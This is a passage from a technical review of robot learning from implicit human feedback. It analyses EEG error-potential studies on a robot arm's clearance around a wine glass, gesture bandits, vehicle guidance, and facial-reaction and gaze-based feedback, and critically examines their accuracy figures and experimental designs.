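People's responses also change with their state of mind. In one study, participants steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their error responses were weaker when the arithmetic was harder. In another, some participants became bored during the second half of a maze task, and their responses shrank. Boredom would be a serious problem in a training run that needed around 125 hours of watching. Trained operators might also react differently from novices. One study tested whether ErrPs could trigger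 an emergency stop when an arm crushed or dropped an object or moved unexpectedly, but its participants had never worked with robots.

The review also describes robots that did learn from people's reactions to them. In a later experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng, NAO looked at one of three objects and a person guessed which one it had chosen. The program decoded the person's reactions with about 82% accuracy and used them to adjust the robot's gaze. Correct guesses rose from 33% (chance level) to 70–90% within 10 to 40 trials.

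In another set of studies, a robot arm used ErrPs as its reward while it learned which action a person wanted for each hand gesture. How well the arm learned correlated strongly with how well the ErrPs were decoded (roughly 0.87 to 0.97). The arm chose among a few distinct options, which is much easier than carrying a can past a bottle. But the person always reacted to something the robot had just done, so the experiments didn't need a separate rule to match brain signals to actions.

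## Learning how much clearance a person wants

In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues had people watch a real robot arm move past a wine glass, and used their live brain signals to adjust how far from the glass the arm passed on later attempts. An earlier paper, *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals*, had used error signals to infer which goal a person had in mind. In the 2021 study, the robot already had the goal, and the brain signals affected only its path.

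### Two numbers to learn

The arm didn't have to learn to reach its target. A motion planner, written in advance, gives the gripper a velocity toward the target from any point on the table and bends that velocity near the glass. Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023), in *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, extended the analysis to 17 people and give the formula. The planner splits the velocity into a part toward the glass and a part along its surface, then multiplies each by a factor:

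toward the glass: 1 − 1/Γ^(1/ρ)

along the surface: 1 + 1/Γ^(1/ρ)

Γ is 1 on the surface of an imaginary sphere around the glass and grows with distance. On the surface the first factor is zero, so the gripper can't get any closer and slides around the sphere until it can head for the target again.

The person's reactions adjust only two settings. The *safety factor* scales the sphere, so at 1.5 the planner treats the glass as 50% wider than it is. The *reactivity*, ρ, determines how early the gripper turns away. At two radii from the center of the sphere, where Γ is 4, the planner removes a quarter of the speed toward the glass with ρ = 1 and 84% with ρ = 8.

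This is a far smaller learning problem than the simulated can task, where the arm had to learn grasping, carrying and avoidance together. It also means a misread brain signal can make the arm pass at the wrong distance but can't stop it from reaching the target. The protection against collisions covers only the gripper, not the rest of the arm, and the planner needs the obstacles' positions, which were fixed and known in these experiments.

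### From a reaction to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backward from behavior to a reward. It starts with examples of good behavior and looks for a reward that would make those examples the sensible thing to do. The examples usually come from an expert. Batzianoulis and colleagues instead used the robot's own movements and let the watcher's brain signals determine how much each one counted:

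1. The arm passes the glass three or five times with random settings, and the decoder estimates the probability p that the watcher saw an error in each movement.
2. Each movement gets a weight of 1 − p.
3. The program fits a reward to the movements, giving more influence to those with higher weights.
4. It searches for the safety factor and reactivity whose path best matches the fitted reward.
5. The arm uses these settings for its next movement, which the program can add to the examples.

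The reward in step 3 is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth function to data. Its inputs are three bell-shaped functions of different widths centered on the glass, so the region of high reward forms a ring around it. The program maximizes Σ wᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ measures how well the reward accounts for movement i and wᵢ is that movement's weight. Fitting the reward and finding new settings took about 13 seconds with three movements and 32 seconds with five.

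Suppose three movements pass the glass at 2, 8 and 12 cm, and the decoder's readings are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which give weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. If the fitted clearance were simply a weighted average, it would be 9.2 cm, compared with 7.3 cm if all three counted equally. One wrong reading has a limited effect because the other movements still count. In one case, the decoder gave two movements weights of 0.91 and 0.81 and a third, very similar movement only 0.35, but the resulting path still ran between movements that the person had accepted.

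The weights are never negative, so a movement the person dislikes is ignored rather than avoided. If the person dislikes all the initial movements equally, three weights of 0.1 lead to the same reward as three weights of 0.9. This should be rare, because people rejected about 27% of movements with random settings, and at that rate they would reject all three about 2% of the time.

### Fewer corrections

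Thirteen able-bodied people aged 20 to 34 took part, eight in the first experiment and five in the second. They pushed a joystick to start the arm and released it if they thought the arm might hit something, which made the arm take a wider path. In the second experiment, the arm also picked up objects and moved them among four positions with obstacles in between. The robot learned eight separate settings, two for each target: one with an object in the gripper and one without.

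| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections with random settings | 60 of 224 (27%) | 41 of 192 (21%) |
| Corrections with learned settings | 9 of 336 (3%) | 24 of 320 (8%) |

Batzianoulis and colleagues say these totals come from all eight and all five participants, but the numbers of movements in their procedure would give exactly these totals with seven and four participants. They don't explain the difference.

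Three initial movements were enough in the first experiment. People corrected 2.2% of later movements when the robot started from three and 2.5% when it started from five, a difference well within the variation between people.

During this phase, the decoder was 83% accurate on brain activity aligned with the moment of release, and 70% accurate when monitoring the whole movement. The 70% is the relevant figure for a robot without a joystick, because nothing would mark the moment to decode. A decoder that never reported an error could have scored roughly 85% in the first experiment, higher than both figures, unless the researchers gave the error and no-error classes equal weight.

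Corrections dropped sharply, but the robot started from random settings, and averaging alone would have reduced them. Suppose random settings produce clearances spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm, and a person rejects anything under 5.4 cm, or 27% of movements. A robot that ignored the brain signals and used the average of three random clearances would fall below 5.4 cm about 9% of the time, or about 4% with five. The observed rates are lower, so the weights may well have helped, but the article has no comparison with equal weights.

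Some indirect evidence suggests that the weights mattered. People whose decoders were less accurate made more corrections (a correlation of −0.66 for continuous decoding). But the same correlation would arise if the decoders missed errors more often than they raised false alarms, because additional errors would then automatically lower accuracy.

### Was it the brain or the hand?

Each person's decoder learned to recognize errors from the moments when that person let go of the joystick. Letting go is a movement, and the brain activity that produces it shows up in an EEG, so the decoder could have learned to detect the release instead of the person's disapproval. The robot would then be getting explicit feedback, but less reliably than from the joystick.

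Batzianoulis and colleagues tested this with seven more people and could analyze data from six. In one condition, the participants held the joystick as before. In the other, an experimenter held it and never let go, even when the arm hit the glass, and the participants rated each movement from 1 to 10 afterward. Ratings of 1 to 3 counted as errors. The average brain responses to errors didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, and their shapes had a correlation of 0.87.

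This makes it unlikely that the release produced the whole signal, but six people are too few to rule out that it contributed. The researchers also shifted each person's average waves in time to find the best match before comparing them. That is reasonable when nobody knows exactly when a passive watcher noticed the problem, but it makes any two waves look more alike. Similar averages also don't guarantee that a decoder trained on releases would work on single movements when the person only watches, as someone who can't use a joystick would. The comparison didn't test this.

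The joystick could also influence learning by changing the path the program received. This was the path the arm actually took, so after a correction it included the swerve away from the glass. In one example, the decoder missed the error and gave the corrected movement a weight of 0.84, so the program learned from a path that the person had already partly corrected.

### One glass, two clearances

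The best evidence of personal preferences in the 2021 study comes from repeating the learning process. Each person in the first experiment went through it several times, starting from new random settings each time. Subject 5's final paths consistently passed closer to the glass than subject 4's. If decoder noise had caused this difference, the two subjects' results should have overlapped much more across repetitions. These subjects are only two examples, though, and the settings learned for different people did overlap.

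No single expert path could have matched both subjects' preferences. A path that suits subject 5 would run too close to the glass for subject 4, and a path that suits subject 4 would make a longer detour than subject 5 wants. A fixed clearance term in the reward has the same problem. Suppose an engineer subtracts k × max(0, c − d) from the reward at each step, where d is the gripper's distance from the glass, c is the required clearance and k scales the penalty. If one person wants 3 cm and another wants 10 cm, then c = 3 lets the arm come too close for the second person, c = 10 sends it too wide for the first, and c = 6.5 suits neither.

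A dense reward with an adjustable c could suit both. The arm might not need retraining for each person, since its policy could take c as an input, just as policies trained with relabeled goals take the goal as an input. The value of c could come from a slider, a few comparisons of clips, or a decoder. Batzianoulis and colleagues' planner is already close to this design, because engineers determined everything about the movement except two numbers. Their results therefore support adjustable engineering at least as much as the use of brain signals.

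Someone still has to know in advance which settings people will want to adjust. If a person dislikes how fast the arm moves, adjusting the safety factor or the reactivity would not fix this. The program would give that movement a low weight and might change the clearance instead.

The measured differences between people were also modest. Iwane and colleagues used a path's length and its smallest distance from the glass to predict whether a person would release the joystick. Models fitted to the person's own releases were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for models fitted to other people's. Most of what makes a path acceptable is therefore common to everyone, and personal criteria change the prediction for only about ten movements in 400. When fitted to the decoder's output instead, the models were right 89.9% and 88.1% of the time. The brain signals thus contained only a little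 information about individual preferences.

Participants generally accepted the widest paths. The instructions asked them to release the joystick if the arm risked a collision, so they couldn't report that it was passing too far away. The experiments therefore measured the smallest clearance each person would tolerate, not necessarily the one they would prefer. By that measure, one large fixed clearance might have been acceptable to nearly everyone.

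Extra clearance also barely lengthened the arm's path here. Iwane and colleagues' measure of path length varied by only about 1% between the shortest and longest paths, while the smallest distance from the glass varied threefold. People might disagree more on a crowded table, where moving away from one object can mean approaching another or taking much longer. A fairer test would let participants report both kinds of mistake, then show them the arm with their own settings and with someone else's, without telling them which was which.

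### Forty minutes before the first lesson

*Mind-controlled robots now one step closer*, EPFL's own account of the 2021 study, says that the robot usually needs only three to five attempts. That count excludes calibration. Each person was first recorded for 40 minutes while watching about 400 movements and releasing the joystick in about 110 of them, so that the program could train a personal decoder.

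For each of those 400 movements, the program had a record of the settings and the joystick showed whether the person accepted the movement. That was already enough to work out how much clearance the person wanted. The model that was right 92.2% of the time used this kind of data and no brain signals. If clearance were the only question, 400 answers would be far more than necessary. If the arm halved a 20 cm range after each answer to "was that too close?", five consistent answers would narrow it to less than 1 cm.

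Personal calibration is therefore worthwhile only if the decoder remains useful for later tasks. The second experiment gives some evidence that it does, since one decoder served for eight sets of settings. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) also report, in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, that a decoder can transfer between sessions. They found that the signals also reflect the size of an error, which could help a robot distinguish a path that is slightly too close from one that is much too close.

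A decoder trained on other people, like those in the can-carrying experiments, avoids the calibration, and Kim argues that systems that need it for each user are hard to scale up. But a shared decoder can settle on the wrong setting, as Iwane, Porssut and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing the human-avatar mapping based on EEG error related potentials*, found in virtual reality. Their program pulled an avatar's hand toward a target to help the user reach it. Too much help made people feel that the virtual body wasn't theirs. A learning algorithm chose among 17 strengths, using decoded error signals as its reward:

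| Source of feedback | Strength chosen, on average |
|---|---|
| Direct questions, in an earlier study | 1.93 |
| Personal decoder, aligned with the start of the distortion | 1.96 |
| Personal decoder, continuous | 1.94 |
| Shared decoder, aligned with the start of the distortion | 3.93 |
| Shared decoder, continuous | 2.95 |

With personal decoders, the algorithm took 70 to 77 trials to reach almost the same setting as it had with direct questions. The shared decoder saved about 90 minutes of calibration, but it led to strengths that were, on average, above the level at which people began to reject the avatar's body as their own. That difference wasn't statistically significant, with only 11 people using the shared decoder. The equivalent mistake with a robot arm would be passing closer to the glass than the person wants.

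### Users with motor disabilities

Every participant in the 2021 study was able-bodied and used a joystick, although EPFL's account describes a program that responds to "a patient's brain". The later studies of clearance and avatars also recruited healthy people.

*Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test with disabled users. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight able-bodied people steered a real Jaco arm toward a target by moving one hand on a table. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped responding and rose 5 cm. If a decoder detected an error signal, the arm came back down and the person regained control. The decoder was trained on data from 15 other able-bodied people, so participants could begin without calibration. The researchers adjusted only its decision threshold to each person during the first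 90 trials.

Four of the eight people with spinal cord injuries showed no clear error signal, and the shared decoder did no better than chance for them. On average, it caught 46.9% of errors in the group with injuries and 56.4% in the other group. An error counted as caught if the decoder detected it within 1.5 seconds and raised no false alarm before it. The decoder raised no false alarm in 71.9% and 77.9% of normal trials, respectively. Personal decoders, tested afterward on the recordings, caught 55.0% and 71.5% of errors, in the same order. Personal calibration would therefore have helped on average, but three of the five people across both groups for whom the shared decoder failed would have gained nothing from it.

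Lopes-Dias and colleagues don't think the injury itself explains the weaker average response, because the four people with clear signals responded like the able-bodied group. They suggest that mood, medication and age may contribute. A method that uses these signals would have failed for half of this small group, even though the errors were obvious. A path that passes a little too close to a glass would probably produce a weaker response than a robot arm that suddenly stops working.

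Two other studies looked for error signals in groups that included people with motor disabilities. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* (Usama, Niazi and colleagues, 2022) analyzed recordings from 43 people with cerebral palsy, an amputation or a stroke, who each attempted 300 to 400 wrist and ankle movements. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* combined error detection with decoding the person's intended movement, and tested the combination on twelve able-bodied people and one with a spinal cord injury. Neither study had participants teach a robot how they wanted it to move.

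People who can't hold a joystick would also need another way to label errors during calibration. They could rate each movement, as in the control experiment, or watch errors that the researchers programmed, as in the Jaco experiment, though a decoder trained on obvious failures might miss a mild dislike of a path. Batzianoulis and colleagues suggest that an eye tracker could replace the joystick for choosing targets. People who can choose a target by looking at it could presumably also answer "too close" or "fine" that way, and a few such answers might set the clearance without any EEG.

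## Other ways to use unreliable human reactions

A misread brain signal can do much more damage to an arm that learns from scratch with that signal in its reward than it could to the arm that passed the wine glass. Other researchers have limited the damage by having the robot learn fewer things from people's reactions, or by using the reactions for something other than the final reward.

### Three gestures and three movements

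Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the can experiments, used brain signals as a robot arm's only reward. The arm was preprogrammed to move left, right or forward. A person made one of three hand gestures, and a sensor recorded which way the palm faced and how tightly the hand was closed. The arm then made one of its three movements. If the person had meant a different one, the decoder was supposed to detect an ErrP.

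This is a *contextual bandit*, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt consists of a single action. The algorithm estimates the reward for each movement after a given gesture, adds a bonus for movements whose estimates are still uncertain, and picks the one with the highest total. Because no later steps affect the result, each reading can be matched to a single action. With three gestures and three movements, the robot has only nine combinations to learn, and a session of 60 actions provides almost seven readings for each if they are evenly spread. An engineer has also made sure that every movement works, so the worst a wrong reading can do is make the arm choose the wrong movement.

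The program checked two overlapping stretches of brain activity after each movement. It gave a reward of 1 if neither contained an ErrP and 0 otherwise. Checking two stretches makes false alarms more common but missed errors rarer. That is a sensible trade here because a missed error leads to a reward for the wrong movement, while a false alarm only withholds a reward that the right movement will probably get next time.

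Seven people tested the real arm. The decoders averaged 90% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of errors detected and the share of correct movements recognized. The arm made 4 to 7 wrong choices out of 60, compared with about 40 for random guessing. In simulation, also with seven people, the arm made 5 to 19 wrong choices out of 90.

The accuracy figure for the real arm is based on only 34 wrong choices across all seven people. The published detection rates imply that the decoders caught 28 of them. Before each person's session, the program was also pretrained on another person's gestures with perfect simulated feedback. It practiced each gesture three times, for a total of nine trials on a problem with nine combinations. Errors did become significantly rarer in the second half of the simulated sessions, and one person taught the robot successfully without pretraining. But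 the researchers didn't test how well the arm would have done with pretraining alone.

The method may not work as well with many more actions. With 20 gestures and 20 movements, there would be 400 combinations, and an untrained arm would choose wrongly 95% of the time. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues expect people's error responses to weaken when mistakes are that common, and suggest narrowing the possible actions in advance.

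### Guiding early practice

Akinola and colleagues used brain signals to help a robot find its first successes, then trained its final policy without them. Their robot was a simulated vehicle instead of an arm, but they compared completion, dense and brain-guided learning with people watching live. The robot had to reach a fixed goal among obstacles by driving forward 30 cm or turning 30 degrees left or right. The best route took 17 to 19 steps. Training had three stages:

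1. A person watches the robot act at random for 20 minutes. The program uses about 600 of these actions to train a decoder.
2. The person watches the robot attempt the task for 25 minutes, and the decoder labels 1,000 actions as right or wrong. A small neural network learns to predict which action the person would approve of in each situation. Always choosing that action gives a rough policy.
3. Nobody watches. A new policy learns with PPO from a completion reward of 100, a collision penalty of 100 and a cost of 1 per step. The rough policy controls 80% of attempts at first, and its share falls steadily to zero by the middle of training.

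Like the demonstrations for real arms, the rough policy only has to supply early successes, so it can be wrong in many places. If the decoder keeps labeling a bad left turn as good, the rough policy will make that turn, but the final policy gets no reward for copying it. If the decoded signals had been the reward, someone would have had to watch all of the training. Each participant spent about 55 minutes, including an introduction and a test of the decoder.

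However, like potential-based shaping, this approach discards preferences along with mistakes. If a watcher wants the robot to stay farther from a chair, that preference might affect the rough policy, but it isn't part of the final reward.

Akinola and colleagues first replaced the person with a program that gave correct feedback 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. The robot struggled to learn from the completion reward and penalties alone. With feedback that was at least 60% accurate, it learned about as well as with a dense reward, which also penalized distance from the goal and facing away from it.

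A few percentage points of label accuracy matter a lot, as a rough calculation shows. A route of 18 steps with three possible actions at each has 54 step-action pairs, so 1,000 labels provide about 18 for each pair. If the labels are 55% accurate, averaging those 18 would rank the right action above a particular wrong one about 73% of the time. This rises to 89% with 60% accuracy and more than 99% with 70%.

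Akinola and colleagues tested the guidance live with seven people. For the five whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate, they report better final performance with the guidance than with either the completion reward or the dense reward alone. The other two decoders, at 56% and 57%, were too inaccurate to produce a useful rough policy.

The live results don't establish a sharp threshold at 60%. The five-minute accuracy test covered only about 200 actions, so its margin of error was about seven points either way. If the robot chose its three actions equally often in that test, about two thirds of them were wrong, and a decoder that always reported an error would have scored 67%. The robots' learning is better evidence that the five decoders were useful than their accuracy scores are.

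The task was also narrow. The goal stayed in one place because 1,000 labels were too few to learn about several goals, and the starting position varied within a square only 20 cm wide. A seven-joint arm would encounter far more situations than a vehicle making almost the same trip each time.

The completion reward's penalties may also have put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Without discounting, a robot that can't find the goal loses 100 by crashing immediately but 120 by driving around until time runs out. This could be one reason robots trained on that reward alone had trouble learning to avoid obstacles.

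### Collecting the reactions before training

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, kept brain signals in the reward but reduced their weight over time. Their learner played simple grid games. Before it began playing, each person watched 10 or 20 automatically generated games while a decoder labeled every move. The program then fitted a model of a player who usually makes good moves. Because the model allows for bad moves, a single wrong label has less influence on it.

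The program derived an extra reward from this model, multiplied it by 3e^(−n/80) after n games, and added it to the game's own reward. The weight falls from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.07 after 300, so wrong readings can mislead the learner early on but have almost no effect by the end.

Each person watched 20 games and provided between 361 and 681 readings on average. Using the decoder to evaluate every move during training instead required about 1,900 to 2,300 readings. At 1.5 seconds per move, the 20-game approach reduces the average watching time from about 52 minutes to 13. The learner also mastered the maze game about twice as fast as it did without feedback.

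Xu and colleagues also tested whether a decoder trained on one game works on another. If it does, researchers could train the decoder on an easy game whose correct moves they already know, then use it for new tasks. For the maze, decoders trained on a game of catching a falling egg had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for decoders trained on the maze itself. Decoders trained on a simpler game, in which a cursor moves left or right toward a target, reached only 0.69. All three games show a small object moving between squares every 1.5 seconds, so these results are weak evidence about transfer to a robot arm.

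The same researchers found that explicit human feedback is unreliable at this pace. They asked online workers to press one key for each correct move in a maze and another for each wrong one. After excluding workers who responded to fewer than half of the moves, they found that the rest correctly labeled only 74% of correct moves and 53% of wrong ones. Decoders averaged 70% and 73% on a maze game. But the workers were unsupervised, and the pace was suited to EEG. A robot that waited for each key press would probably get much more accurate feedback.

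### Faces as evidence about what people want

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used facial reactions to work out which outcomes people wanted. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the score, so they had a reason to care, and the researchers knew which events should please them. The researchers didn't ask the viewers to teach the taxi, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

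A neural network learned to predict the points for an event from each viewer's facial and head movements around that time. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could also apply it to other tasks. For the taxi, the program calculated how well each of the six possible rankings of passengers, roadblocks and parked cars explained the reactions so far.

This limits the effect of any one misread face. If a right reading multiplies the odds of the true ranking over a rival by 1.5 and a wrong one divides them by 1.5, then 12 right readings and 8 wrong ones raise the odds by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

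Faces are hard to interpret even for people. Six of the researchers watched the recordings and tried to rank the objects with their meanings hidden. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network did better than chance on games it hadn't trained on. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi scored higher than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven the program ended up favoring rankings that lead to the best driving.

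The researchers then tried the network on a real robot arm that sorted objects for recycling. Putting a can in the bin earned 2 points, and putting anything else in it lost 1. The arm followed eight preset trajectories, each shorter than 20 seconds, and 14 of the original viewers each watched seven. The network scored how positive each person's reactions were throughout a trajectory. When these scores were averaged across people, the resulting ranking of the eight trajectories had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by points (p = 0.034). Without ties, this would mean the two rankings agreed on 85% of pairs.

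This suggests that reactions to a driving game can help a program evaluate a robot arm, but Cui and colleagues didn't train a manipulation policy on them. Ranking eight complete attempts is much easier than finding the bad movement among hundreds of steps. The rankings could be used in the same way as people's choices between clips. However, averaging over 14 people removes individual preferences, and paying viewers according to the score gave them all the same goal. The experiment therefore tested whether faces reveal a known reward, much as experiments with scripted teachers do for comparisons. It didn't test whether faces reveal an unstated preference, such as wanting more clearance.

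### A frown that prompts a question

A robot can also check a doubtful reading of a person's reaction with that person before acting on it. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), a real Kinova arm did this while helping people build a bench and pack boxes. If a person's face or speech suggested a problem during or shortly after a movement, the arm paused and asked a neutral question, such as whether everything was going according to plan. If the person said nothing was wrong, the program temporarily required stronger evidence from faces before asking again.

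Half of the 28 participants used this arm, and the other half used one that waited for people to report errors. During assembly, the arm that also monitored reactions took 9.0 seconds on average to detect an error, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other arm. It detected every error that participants noticed. Faces and spoken reactions prompted 38.5% of these detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, although the face model was not trained on any packing task.

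If the robot misreads a facial reaction, it only pauses and asks a question, and participants generally liked the questions. But the person's answer is explicit feedback, and the facial reaction only determines when the robot asks for it. The arm also didn't use the answers to learn a better policy. It just apologized and carried out a preprogrammed correction.

Facial reactions are also much slower than ErrPs. During assembly, the detections that began with a facial or spoken reaction came an average of 7.7 seconds after the error, and an arm that acts ten times a second would have taken 77 more steps in that time. A program that turned the facial reaction directly into a reward would have to guess which step the person reacted to. Asking the person what went wrong avoids this problem.

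Reactions become harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people. They reacted to 42 of the arm's 43 errors, but many of their reactions were just as common when nothing had gone wrong:

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of visits in which it occurred apart from errors |
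|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, since a visit lasted more than five minutes on average and an error was a single event. Still, a program that treated smiles as approval would have rewarded many errors. Grimaces were a much clearer sign of trouble, but about four in five errors didn't produce one, so the absence of a grimace is weak evidence that the arm did well. Helping the robot by hand was common and specific to errors, so a robot might learn more from a person stepping in than from their facial expressions.

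People also smiled at their companions and at passersby, and in 38% of visits they used their phones while the robot was working normally. Some reacted with surprise, but not disapproval, when the arm succeeded at something it had failed at before. The average delay before a reaction was 18.8 seconds, but delays varied widely, and a few very late reactions may account for much of that average. Stiber and colleagues suggest using scene information and gaze direction to work out what a person is reacting to.

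### Blood flow, later brain responses and gaze

Blood-flow recordings (fNIRS) tolerate movement better than EEG, but the signal lags five to seven seconds behind events. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated arm and two video games. Their decoders had an average F1 score of 67% when separating good behavior from bad, and 46% when separating three levels of performance. F1 combines the share of cases that a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The decoders transferred poorly to new people, but a little data from the new person improved them.

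In their later work with the simulated arm, Santaniello and colleagues also used the decoded signals to choose which stored attempts the learning algorithm practiced on most. This helped modestly and left the reward unchanged. Across all their methods, the brain signals helped most when used from the start of training. They still helped somewhat once the arm succeeded 20% of the time, but not after that. This fits the decision to phase out human guidance in the vehicle and maze experiments.

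EEG decoders may need a longer stretch of brain activity for realistic manipulation. In *Evaluating robotic actions* (2025), Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues showed 16 people 1.5-second clips of a robot arm pressing a rod onto model organs in a surgical exercise. The brain's response to poor actions was sustained, and the researchers recommend that decoders prioritize its later parts. The gesture and vehicle experiments used only the first 0.7 or 0.8 seconds after an action began. That may be enough when an arm sets off in the wrong direction, but a press with too little force takes longer to recognize. But the participants were deliberately judging every clip, so someone only half watching might respond differently.

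Researchers mostly use gaze to infer what a person wants the arm to do, rather than whether they like what it did. *Gaze2Act* (2026), for example, uses gaze to guide a vision-language-action model during training and operation. A person may look at a cup because they want the arm to pick it up, but they may also look at it because they are afraid the arm will knock it over.

Gaze recordings can also make a policy worse. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared pick-and-place policies trained with gaze data from demonstrations recorded in different ways. Gaze from natural demonstrations improved the policy, but gaze from people who controlled the robot through a device sometimes made it worse than using no gaze data. This is probably because these people looked more at the gripper, whose position was already available to the robot, and less at the objects and places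 that mattered for the task.
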